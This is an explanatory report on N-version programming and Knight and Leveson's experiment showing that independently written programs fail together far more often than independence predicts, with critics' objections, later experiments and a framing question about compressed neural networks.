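# Do independently built software versions fail together? Knight and Leveson's evidence, and what it implies for compressed and uncompressed neural networks

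## What is N-version programming, and why does it depend on independent failures?

N-version programming is a way of building software that keeps working when part of it is wrong. Several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system runs all the versions side by side on the same inputs and uses the majority's answer. N is the number of versions. A group led by Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, began developing the method in 1975. Engineers have since used it, mostly with two versions, in aircraft controls, railway signalling and nuclear reactor monitoring.

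The idea is older than electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces it to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who recommended checking for errors by giving the same calculation to separate human computers, preferably using different methods. Three years later, Charles Babbage proposed arranging a complicated formula in two distinct ways for his calculating engine. He wrote that if the results agreed, one could be "quite secure of the accuracy of them all".

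Hardware engineers had long relied on plain copying. Three identical circuits and a voter will survive the breakdown of one circuit, since physical parts tend to break at different moments. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and as Avizienis points out, copying a program copies its mistakes too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that if every copy receives the same input, a design mistake that makes one copy fail makes them all fail. However, they also report that in one line of fault-tolerant computers, two loosely synchronised copies of the same software survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. When the inputs are identical, the remedy is design diversity, which means building the redundant components in different ways so that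 they do not share design mistakes. N-version programming applies design diversity to software.

### How the scheme works

Work begins with one specification. It should say what the program must do and leave open how, because any hint about method pushes the teams towards the same solution. It also has to fix the points at which the versions hand over results for comparison, and how far two numerical answers may differ and still count as the same. (Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can disagree in the last digits.)

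The teams then write their versions in isolation. Under the rules Avizienis describes, they may not talk to one another and must send any questions in writing to a coordinating team, which replies either to the team that asked or to all of them. A project can also make the versions differ more by requiring different programming languages, algorithms or tools. All the teams still work from the same specification, and an omission or ambiguity in it can lead even isolated teams to make related mistakes.

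Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a report for Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, sets out what happens when the system runs:

1. The surrounding system gives every version identical data.
2. It waits until each version finishes or runs out of time.
3. It passes the outputs to the voter.
4. It acts on the voter's result and starts the next cycle.

With three versions, the voter can overrule one that disagrees with the other two. A system with only two versions can detect a disagreement but can't determine which version is right, so it needs a safe response when the outputs differ, such as shutting down, switching to a backup, or handing over to a person.

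### Faults, failures and independence

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause. In software, a fault is a mistake in a program's text or design, and a failure is a wrong output, or no output, on a particular input. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. For example, if a program divides by the difference between two sensor readings and its author forgot that the readings can be equal, the program contains a fault, but it fails only when they are equal.

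A coincident failure is one in which two or more versions fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. A second program might avoid the division altogether and still fail on equal readings for a different reason. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the two computer scientists who ran the best-known test of N-version programming, stress this in a later defence of their work, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argue that the voter compares outputs, so the relevant question is whether failures coincide, which counting identical faults cannot settle.

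A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. Littlewood and colleagues explain that failure is still a matter of probability because it is uncertain which inputs will arrive. If a version fails once in 1,000 inputs, the inputs it cannot handle make up a thousandth of the traffic. A second version has its own set of such inputs, and both versions fail on any input that belongs to both sets. The value of the second version therefore depends on how much the two sets overlap.

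Independence is one particular size of overlap. In their original paper Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, use the standard statistical definition: events A and B are independent if learning that B has happened leaves the probability of A unchanged, and the other way round. It follows that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

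Independent versions therefore sometimes fail together by chance. Versions that never failed together would be better than independent ones. Littlewood and colleagues call this negative dependence, where one version is least likely to fail on the inputs where the other is most likely to fail.

The word "independent" has two meanings in this literature, which causes some of the trouble. Teams are independent in the everyday sense if they do not communicate. Their programs' failures are statistically independent only if the probability of failing together equals the product of the individual failure probabilities. A manager can keep the teams apart, but this does not guarantee that the failures will be independent. In its early work, the UCLA group called it a "fundamental conjecture" that separate programming efforts would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. That conjecture is weaker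 than statistical independence, which is needed to justify multiplying the probabilities.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each of two versions fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.001 × 0.001 of inputs, or one in a million. If the two always fail together, both fail on one input in 1,000, and the second version does not improve reliability. The individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so testing each version alone cannot show which case applies.

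Two-out-of-three voting works similarly. Suppose each version fails independently with probability p. The majority is wrong when exactly two versions fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three fail, which has probability p³. The sum is p²(3 − 2p). If p is one in 1,000, the majority fails about three times in a million, more than 300 times less often than a single version. If the three versions always fail together, the majority fails one time in 1,000, as often as a single version.

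Between the extremes, suppose that a tenth of each version's failures fall on inputs that defeat every version, and that the rest are independent.

| Failures per million inputs | All failures independent | One failure in ten shared by all | Versions always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of two versions | 1 | about 101 | 1,000 |
| At least two of three versions | about 3 | about 102 | 1,000 |

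Nearly all the joint failures in the middle column come from the shared tenth, and going from two versions to three changes almost nothing. Voting still helps there by a factor of about ten, but an engineer who assumed independence would have predicted a factor of more than 300.

Majority voting among three independent versions improves on a single version only if each version fails less than half the time. At p = 0.6 the formula gives 0.648, so the majority is wrong more often than one version alone. The table also counts every coincident failure as a system failure, which is stricter than some designers would accept. Two versions can fail with different wrong answers, and comparing them then at least reveals the problem. With a yes-or-no output, the wrong answers can't differ, so the comparison doesn't offer this protection.

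Multiplying probabilities is attractive because testing a single program to high reliability takes so many trials. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an engineer who wants 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands must watch it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For once in 10,000 the number is 46,000, and at the same rate one in a million would take about 4.6 million. Civil aviation rules are stricter still, and are usually read as requiring a catastrophic failure rate of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Testing two programs to one in 1,000, with a few thousand trials each, seems to give a combined failure rate of one in a million, but nearly all of that apparent reliability comes from assuming that the programs fail independently.

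### Early uses, and agreement as a substitute for checking

N-version programming was already in service by the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson cite the Airbus A310's controls for its slats and flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. Two programs ran on different microprocessors, and a difference above a set threshold disconnected the system after a short delay. Simcox adds that the chips were an Intel 8085 and a Motorola 6800, that separate design teams wrote the software, and that brakes froze the surfaces in place when the programs disagreed. The aircraft could fly and land with frozen surfaces, but it could not safely tolerate surfaces that ran away or moved unevenly. The design target for such events was a probability below one in a billion per hour. According to Simcox, that figure depended on the two software designs being independent. Nobody had reported an erroneous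 deployment in 750,000 flying hours up to May 1985, but that is far too few hours to confirm the target.

Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points, signals and traffic around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red. A two-version design suits a system like this, which can stop when in doubt. The later Airbus A320 could not so easily do without its flight controls. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes computers that each contain a control channel and a monitor channel. When the two channels disagree for long enough, that computer drops out and another takes over. With two types of computer and two channels in each, the aircraft had four software packages, where one would have been functionally enough.

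According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against software diversity for its 777 because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication protects against mistakes in the requirements.

Advocates also expected N-version programming to reduce the slow, expensive work of determining the correct output for thousands of test cases. They argued that testers could instead run two versions on many inputs and accept any output on which both agreed. Some also suggested that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would compensate. Knight and Leveson cite one proposal to buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

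Comparing versions in this way, known as back-to-back testing, finds faults. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that it caught 31 of 33 distinct faults when researchers repeated the testing of three reactor-protection programs. In an earlier experiment on a different program, it caught 123 of 270, no worse than the alternatives. Bishop attributes part of the gap to procedure. Researchers in the reactor study investigated every disagreement, while those in the earlier experiment counted a fault as found only if a correct majority outvoted the faulty versions.

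But comparing outputs cannot detect a failure when both versions give the same wrong answer. In the example above, a million test inputs would produce 1,000 failures in each version. If the failures were independent, about one input would make both versions fail, and that failure could go undetected. If the versions always failed together with the same wrong answer, all 1,000 would go undetected. Knight and Leveson note that two earlier experiments treated agreement as correctness and so could have missed common errors. In their own 1986 experiment, they checked 27 versions against a separate reference program and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.

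### The same question for neural networks

A neural network is a program whose rules come from training instead of being written by engineers. Engineers choose its general structure, called the architecture, which contains thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They then train the network on many examples, such as labeled photographs, adjusting the weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. A trained network still fails on particular inputs, for instance by mislabeling a photograph, but usually no single line of code is at fault.

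Large networks take a lot of memory and computation, so engineers compress them. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 32-bit weight may be rounded to the nearest of the 256 values that 8 bits allow. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, often those already closest to zero, so that the computer can skip them. Some methods then train the network a little more to recover lost accuracy. This report calls an original network and a compressed network made from its trained weights a derived pair.

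An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. For an image, an attacker with access to the network's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the output, then change many pixels at once in the most damaging direction. The altered image may look the same to a person. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another that the attacker never used.

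Many organisations that deploy a compressed network still have the original, so a second "version" would cost them almost nothing. They could run both on every input and treat a disagreement as a warning, much as the A310 did with its two programs. Compression changes the numbers, but the compressed network takes its training data, its architecture and most of what its weights encode from the original. The arithmetic above also assumes that inputs are drawn at random, whereas an attacker can search for inputs on which both networks fail. Do a network and its compressed copy fail differently enough for one to expose an attack on the other?

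## What did Knight and Leveson's experiment find?

By the early 1980s, several groups had found mistakes that separately written programs shared. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment in which John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis found 21 related faults, and a report that common faults had appeared in about half of Europe's practical systems with redundant software. None of this work was designed to measure how far the programs departed from independence, so it could not support a statistical conclusion. To measure that departure, Knight and Leveson gathered 27 programs written from one specification, ran them all on a million inputs, and compared the number of coincident failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently.

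### The task

Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a study with three versions. Each input describes up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and supplies a set of parameters. The program tests the points against 15 conditions. The first condition holds if any two consecutive points are farther apart than a given length, and the second holds if any three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Others concern angles, triangle areas and the distance of points from a line. Several conditions repeat these tests on points that are not consecutive, so one misunderstanding of the geometry can affect more than one condition.

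The program then combines the conditions in pairs. For each pair, an input table specifies whether both conditions must hold, one is enough, or the pair does not matter. The results fill a 15-by-15 table. The program reduces that table to a list of 15 entries and gives the launch signal only if every entry is true. Each input therefore produces 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 true-or-false results.

Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, or if it hit an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. This definition is strict, because in a real system only the launch decision would have any effect, and that decision can be right even when an intermediate result is wrong.

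Knight and Leveson rewrote the Research Triangle Institute's specification to address ambiguities the institute had encountered, which removed one easy explanation for shared failures. To keep harmless rounding differences from counting as failures, they also gave every programmer the same function for comparing decimal numbers, which uses only the six most significant digits. This function later contributed to one of the faults.

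### The programmers

Students in senior and graduate computer science classes wrote the programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All the programs were in Pascal, but the two universities used different compilers and computers. Knight and Leveson explained the purpose of the experiment and told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Students emailed questions, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. The students could consult any textbook or mathematician, as separate companies would.

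Twenty-six of the 27 programmers filled in a questionnaire. Fourteen were working towards a first degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Twenty-one had less than a year of programming experience outside their degree courses, and two had more than five years. On average, respondents spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging it. Twenty-one of them also estimated their program's reliability, with a median estimate of 95%. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers thought.

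### The acceptance test and the million inputs

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to produce the correct output for each of 200 randomly generated inputs. Each program had a different set of 200, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

In their later reply to critics, Knight and Leveson explained that they kept this test short so that it would not remove the faults they wanted to study. If the acceptance inputs resembled the later million, a version that fails on a fraction p of inputs would pass the test with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That probability is about 14% for the worst version in the experiment, which failed on 0.97% of inputs, and about 87% for a version with the average failure rate of 0.07%. The test therefore kept out badly broken programs but very few others, which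 is one reason critics later objected to it.

The main run lasted from May to September 1984 on 15 computers. A test program generated random radar echoes and parameters that, according to the reply, followed what Boeing engineers considered a realistic pattern of use. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, adds that the coordinates ran from −40 to 40, rounded to the nearest tenth, and were not spread evenly over that range. Each input represented an unusual event, such as a new object entering the radar's field of view. At one such event every ten minutes, a million inputs correspond to roughly 20 years of operation.

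A 28th program, which Knight and Leveson call the gold program, supplied the correct answers. The Research Triangle Institute had written it in Fortran and run it on several million test cases. For the new experiment, it was translated into Pascal and reviewed in detail at the University of Virginia.

The findings depend on the gold program being correct, and the results give good reason to trust it. Six of the students' versions matched it on all one million inputs, so any mistake in the gold program that affected those inputs must also have been present, with the same effect, in six programs written by students who had not seen it. Knight and Leveson concede that all 28 programs could share an undetected fault, but they point out that this would only strengthen their conclusion, since it would be one more common fault.

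### How often the versions failed

The individual programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 versions (2, 4, 5, 10, 15 and 27) never failed, version 1 failed twice, and version 13 failed four times. Twenty-three versions gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007, or one input in 1,400. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, just over half of the 18,962 failures across all versions.

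Failures also coincided much more than Knight and Leveson had expected. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed on each of two of those inputs.

To interpret the figure of 1,255, we need to compare it with the number that chance alone would produce. Knight and Leveson calculated that number from the failure rates of the individual versions.

### The number that independence predicts

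Write p₁ for the failure rate of version 1, p₂ for that of version 2, and so on up to p₂₇. Version 8, for example, failed 323 times in a million, so p₈ is 0.000323. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is the product of their individual chances of success:

P0 = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that version 1 fails and every other version succeeds is the same product with p₁ in place of (1 − p₁). Adding up the corresponding terms for all 27 versions gives P1, the probability that exactly one version fails:

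P1 = P0 × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

Whatever remains is the probability that two or more versions fail:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

The published failure counts give a P0 of 0.981165 and a P1 of 0.018708, so Pmore is about 0.000127. If the versions failed independently, we would therefore expect about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, nearly ten times as many.

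Counting by pairs gives almost the same figure. If versions fail independently, the expected number of shared failures for any two is the product of their failure counts divided by a million. The sum over all 351 pairs is about 128, which is slightly too high because an input on which three versions fail is counted as three pairs. About 90 of the 128 involve version 22, because it failed so often.

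The full breakdown shows a larger discrepancy than the tenfold one in the total. The observed figures below come from Knight and Leveson's counts, and the expected figures come from applying their model to the individual failure rates.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| One | 15,206 | 18,708 |
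| Two | 551 | 126 |
| Three | 343 | 0.45 |
| Four | 242 | 0.001 |
| Five | 73 | practically 0 |
| Six | 32 | practically 0 |
| Seven | 12 | practically 0 |
| Eight | 2 | practically 0 |

Both columns contain the same total number of failures, but the failures in the experiment fell on fewer inputs, and each of those inputs was more likely to make several programs fail. Exactly two versions failed together about four times as often as predicted under independence. Three or more failed together 704 times, whereas independent versions would probably not do so even once in a million inputs.

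### The statistical test

Could 1,255 be a fluke? Under independence, each input is like a toss of a heavily weighted coin that comes up "coincident failure" with probability Pmore. The number of coincident failures in n inputs, which Knight and Leveson call K, then follows a binomial distribution, the standard description of how many successes occur in a fixed number of independent trials. With n equal to a million, the normal, or bell-shaped, curve approximates this distribution. The distance between observation and prediction, in standard deviations, is

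z = (K − n × Pmore) / √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore)).

If the versions failed independently, the expected count would be 126.8, with a standard deviation of about 11.3. The observed count of 1,255 is roughly 100 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson report a z of 100.51. Recalculating from their published failure counts gives about 100.2, which doesn't change the result. Rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level required only a z above 2.33, or a count of about 153.

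*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) recalculates the expected number of coincident failures and also gets 127. It warns that the normal approximation can be poor when a probability is so close to zero, but adds that the gap between expected and observed failures is far too wide for this to matter. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) later applied the same test to programs written by AI.

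A large z mostly reflects the number of inputs, not how strongly the versions depend on one another. With a million inputs, even a modest excess of shared failures would have been clearly statistically significant. The practical importance of the result depends on the ratio of observed to expected shared failures, which varies a great deal from one pair of versions to another.

### Individual pairs

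Knight and Leveson published the number of shared failures for each of the 162 pairs of one Virginia version and one Irvine version. If the two versions in a pair failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be the product of their failure counts divided by a million, the number of test cases.

| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
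|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 0.30 | 323 |
| 7 (71) | 12 (427) | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 (2,297) | 25 (97) | 0.22 | 94 |
| 3 (2,297) | 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 11 | 15 |
| 3 (2,297) | 24 (260) | 0.60 | 0 |

Versions 8 and 20 are the most striking case. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, but it failed on every input where version 8 failed. Comparing the two programs would therefore never expose a failure of version 8 through a correct answer from version 20. A correct answer from version 8 could expose some of version 20's failures, because version 20 also failed on 613 inputs that version 8 handled correctly.

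Versions 6 and 22 failed together about as often as independence predicts. They shared 15 failures where about 11 were expected, and chance alone would produce 15 or more about 15% of the time. Version 24 shared no failures with any of the nine Virginia versions, which is also consistent with independence, since only about one was expected in total. Of the 90 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 54 shared no failures.

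So the excess came from clusters of programs rather than from a mild dependence spread evenly over all 27. Version 25 failed 97 times, sharing 94 of those failures with version 3 and 94 with version 8. Versions 3, 8 and 25 must therefore have failed together on at least 91 inputs. Version 20 also failed on those inputs, because it failed wherever version 8 did. Versions 12 and 14 both failed on all 71 inputs where version 7 failed, so a voting system built from versions 7, 12 and 14 would have given no protection against any failure of version 7.

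Bad habits picked up at the same university do not appear to be the main cause of the shared failures. Counting each pair of versions separately, pairs from different universities had 1,773 shared failures, about 30 times the expected 59. The remaining 2,777 were in pairs from the same university, about 40 times the expected 69. The excess was only modestly smaller between universities, even though the programmers were 3,000 miles apart and had different teachers and computers. Knight and Leveson also report that every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

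### The faults behind the failures

The experimenters traced the failures to 45 faults and corrected them all. The number of faults in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. About half the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson describe four examples of faults that survived the acceptance test. Two were "non-correlated", meaning that each occurred in only one version. In the first, a programmer wrote a function that calculated an answer but, on one path through the code, forgot to assign it to the function's result. None of the compilers checked for this. On that path, the function returned whatever value was already in that part of memory, which was only sometimes acceptable. The version failed 607 times because of this fault.

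The second error was a wrong index. A programmer passed the coordinates of three points to a function but typed y[i] where the second point needed y[j], so that point had the wrong y coordinate. Several students made similar mistakes in different places. This one caused 1,297 failures, and Knight and Leveson were surprised that such a basic error did not cause more. The likely reason is that most of the conditions hold if at least one set of points passes a test, so an error about one set changes the answer only when no other set passes.

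Knight and Leveson found the correlated faults more obscure. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, because between zero and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. At six significant digits it fails for angles close to 180 degrees, where the cosine hardly changes. Suppose three points form an angle of 3.14079 radians and the condition holds for any angle below 3.14119. The comparison function distinguishes the two angles, so a program that compares them directly finds that the condition holds. Their cosines are about −0.99999968 and −0.99999992, which are equal to six digits, so a program that compares the cosines wrongly finds that it does not.

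This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on only eight inputs. That is still more than chance would produce, because independent faults at these rates would coincide less than once in a million inputs. Even so, this shared mistake explains very few of the 1,255 coincident failures.

The other correlated fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect such a line by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. The oversight caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the counts differed because the two programs used different methods around it. The first version also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. If the two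 faults were independent, the expected number of shared failures in a million inputs would be about 0.009.

Faults like these take effect only in special circumstances, which helps explain why 200 tests did not reveal them. Knight varied two input numbers and held the others fixed to map the regions where two faults in these programs caused failures. Each region was a solid patch where the program always failed. One was large enough to map on a grid with a spacing of 0.2, while the other required a spacing of one millionth. Testing an input just outside such a patch would not reveal the patch.

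Knight and Leveson blamed the cosine fault on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault on a poor understanding of geometry. In their opinion, none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or omission in the specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a fuller study of the faults, found that some programmers had made equivalent errors, and that other errors that looked unrelated caused failures on the same inputs.

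### What the authors concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent failures did not hold "for the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and called for further experiments. They wrote that an N-version system might be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, but that their result did not mean that N-version programming doesn't work or that nobody should use it. A designer might still reach the required reliability by using more versions, provided the calculation allowed for coincident failures.

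Knight and Leveson's practical advice changed slightly between drafts. In an early manuscript, they recommended deferring the use of N-version programming in crucial systems, such as those on which lives depend, until there was more evidence. In the January 1986 journal version, which they quote in their reply, they limited this advice to systems whose reliability analysis had assumed that versions fail independently.

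Knight and Leveson also noted that their programs, at 327 to 1,004 lines, were far shorter than most real-time systems, in which many faults arise where components connect. The result therefore applies to duplicating a small, critical part of a system, which they thought was what most projects could afford anyway. Another limit they discussed was that the programmers were students, though many had worked professionally and all were about to enter the profession. Experience did not obviously help, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program with several faults that other versions shared.

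The paper closes by comparing software with redundant hardware. Hardware engineers look for ways that several components could fail together and change the designs to make those failures less likely, rather than relying on separate design teams to make different mistakes by chance. Knight and Leveson suggested that software might need equivalent techniques, and expected them to be hard to develop.

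## Did the critics or later experiments overturn the finding?

The main critics of the experiment were Algirdas Avizienis, whose group had developed N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected mainly to how the programs were written, and argued that programs produced under proper discipline would rarely fail together. In about 1990 Knight and Leveson published a reply that quoted the criticisms and answered them one at a time.

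### The case against the experiment

Avizienis regarded N-version programming as a whole development process, with written isolation rules, a coordinating team that records every communication, formal reviews and deliberate differences between the versions. He held that the numbers from any one study reflect its process, specification and programmers, so nobody should extrapolate from them while the process is still developing. He also applied this to his own group's five studies, in which the group had played down numerical predictions. On this view, Knight and Leveson had measured only "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers".

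The UCLA group's latest study, run with the avionics company Honeywell, differed considerably from Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which students each wrote a program alone, as a class project, with no imposed development method. At UCLA, two-person teams worked full-time for 12 weeks in the summer, on research assistants' pay. They wrote an automatic landing system for an airliner from a 64-page specification, and each program had at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson's launch-interceptor specification took six pages and, according to Avizienis and Lyu, could be programmed in 327 lines. Joseph added that 200 acceptance inputs were far too few for life-critical software.

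The UCLA results also looked much better. Six teams each used a different language (Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog and T). The researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these faults was identical. Later testing revealed five more faults, including one identical pair, and code inspection revealed another six, all different. Bishop attributes both shared faults to procedural lapses, namely some illegible text and a failure to respond to a change in the specification. The group then tightened its rules to prevent these lapses. If shared mistakes come from such lapses, a better process should eliminate most of them. Kelly concluded in 1989 that the independence assumption "can hold if a 'best practice' development paradigm is used".

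### Was it N-version programming at all?

The claim that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming is the weakest of the objections. Avizienis himself reports that his group defined the method from the beginning as independently generating two or more equivalent programs from the same specification. Knight and Leveson did that, and modelled their procedure on the earlier UCLA studies. Avizienis described the fuller process as complete enough for practical use only in 1990, six years after the launch-interceptor programs ran.

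Several of the more specific charges were mistaken. Avizienis wrote that Knight and Leveson had not documented their isolation rules, but their 1986 paper sets them out. He and Lyu wrote that the experiment had used a single true-or-false value to represent 241 conditions, but it had compared all 241. Avizienis also objected to the word "experiment" because it implies a procedure that others can repeat. But Knight and Leveson had published their specification, and according to Shape of Code, Ron and colleagues used it in 2026 to repeat the study with AI-written programs.

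Joseph objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any simultaneous failure of a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a usable majority has still failed to do its job. They also repeated the vote separately on each element of the output, as one critic had suggested, and got identical results. Their reply is right for a system that has to keep working, such as a flight control computer. Joseph's distinction still matters for a system that can stop safely, because different wrong answers at least give a warning. Lyu himself later used the broader definition in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), which counted versions as failing together whether or not their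 wrong outputs matched.

### Students, small programs and light testing

The objection to student programmers is fair, but it applies equally to the UCLA study. Knight and Leveson could not see why summer pay or two extra weeks would make the UCLA students' mistakes less alike. They suggested that students might make more varied mistakes than professionals, which would make coincident failures rarer. Their only evidence came from one participant, which is too little to settle the question either way. That participant had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, and their faults caused failures that correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

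Both sides have a point about the quality of the programs. Knight and Leveson noted that their launch-interceptor programs averaged 1.6 faults after development, against 1.8 in the UCLA study. But the UCLA programs were more than twice as long, so they had at most one and a half faults per thousand lines, against about three in the launch-interceptor programs. Still, most of the launch-interceptor programs rarely failed, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result as a product of bad software.

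Knight and Leveson answered the objection about scale by arguing that both projects were tiny, since even a medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. They also argued that the UCLA specification was long because it contained much of the design, including exact algorithms for basic operations such as integrators and filters, and intermediate values for the programs to compare. The UCLA researchers themselves reported that programmers had generally followed the diagrams from top to bottom, and that part of the logic was overspecified. Their system could also repair a failed version by giving it internal values from the others, which works only if all the versions keep the same internal variables.

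A specification like that leaves the programs less room to differ, which Avizienis warned against in his own guidance. But Knight and Leveson admitted that they were giving only an informal opinion when they called their own programs very different. Neither side had an accepted way to measure diversity.

Bishop's objection to the task is stronger than the objection to its size. The launch-interceptor problem combines many conditions in a way that often hides a program's internal mistakes, and this alone could make coincident failures ten or a hundred times more frequent than independence predicts. He suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case. The tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found may therefore be larger than other tasks would produce.

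Knight and Leveson had weaker support for their claim that no scientific data showed that testing of any kind affects shared faults. They cited a 1988 study in which Timothy Shimeall and Leveson used eight versions of a program to compare voting with methods of removing faults. In that study, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. One plausible reason is that testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

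But a NASA-sponsored experiment with 20 programs supports the critics' claim that heavier testing would have removed many shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* lists 61 distinct faults in those programs, seven of which were similar across versions. Some of these seven appeared in as many as 14 programs. Most were trivial, and proper testing would easily have caught them. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification. Comparing the programs two at a time could have eliminated about 90% of all the faults. These results don't show whether the remaining failures would have been independent.

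### Identical faults and coincident failures

The critics' main evidence was that the UCLA study had found only two identical pairs among 93 faults. Knight and Leveson's most important reply was that a voter compares outputs, not faults.

Counting identical faults can understate or overstate how often programs fail together. Some of the faults that made the launch-interceptor programs fail together were in entirely different parts of the code, while the cosine mistake that four programs shared hardly ever made more than one of them fail on the same input.

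The UCLA researchers ran their programs on 1,000 simulated inputs. Knight and Leveson could find no published failure rates and no test of independence, and 1,000 inputs would have been far too few for such a test anyway. Over a million inputs, the 351 possible pairs of Knight and Leveson's own programs shared 4,550 failures, or about 13 per pair. If the UCLA group had run six of those programs, picked at random, the 15 possible pairs would have produced about 0.2 shared failures in total, on average, over 1,000 inputs. The researchers would usually have seen none, even though Knight and Leveson's programs clearly violated independence.

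Knight and Leveson also pointed out that identical faults made up a much larger share of the faults found after acceptance (two of 11) than of those found before it (two of 82). This would fit the idea that testing removes isolated mistakes more readily than shared ones, but a single pair on each side is very weak evidence.

### What the other experiments measured

Most of the other studies had aims besides testing independence, and only some of them produced evidence about it.

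| Experiment | Programs | Design | Evidence on shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 1978 | 7 | Four chosen from 16, plus three by the researchers | 32 inputs, no test of independence |
| Kelly, 1983 | 18 | Airport scheduler, three forms of specification | 100 inputs, no test of independence |
| Project on Diverse Software, 1986 | 3 | Reactor protection, teams in three countries | Two faults common to two programs; a follow-up measured dependence |
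| UCLA/Honeywell, 1987 | 6 | Automatic landing, six languages | Two identical pairs among 93 faults, no test of independence |
| Shimeall and Leveson, 1988 | 8 | Voting compared with fault removal | Testing unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures |
| NASA and four universities, 1985–1991 | 20 | Aircraft acceleration from redundant sensors | About 921,000 inputs, independence rejected |
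| Chinese University of Hong Kong, 2002–2005 | 34 | The NASA task again | 100,000 inputs, 57 coincident failures |

In Kelly's experiment, some programmers worked from specifications in a formal algebraic language, some from a structured design notation and some from English. Bishop concludes from this and similar work that formal notations reduce the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities. He is less sure that giving teams different specifications prevents them from making the same design mistakes. Using different specifications also adds the risk that they won't be equivalent.

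The Project on Diverse Software, in which Bishop took part, gives the critics better support than the UCLA study does. Experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland wrote a simple nuclear reactor protection system under good quality control. When the researchers ran the finished programs against one another, they found no design mistakes, only faults caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults were confined to one program, and two were common to two programs. Bishop adds that the gain in reliability came close to what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

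A follow-up used early drafts of the same programs, which still contained many mistakes. The researchers modified them so that they could switch on individual faults, and then calculated for each pair of faults

D = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

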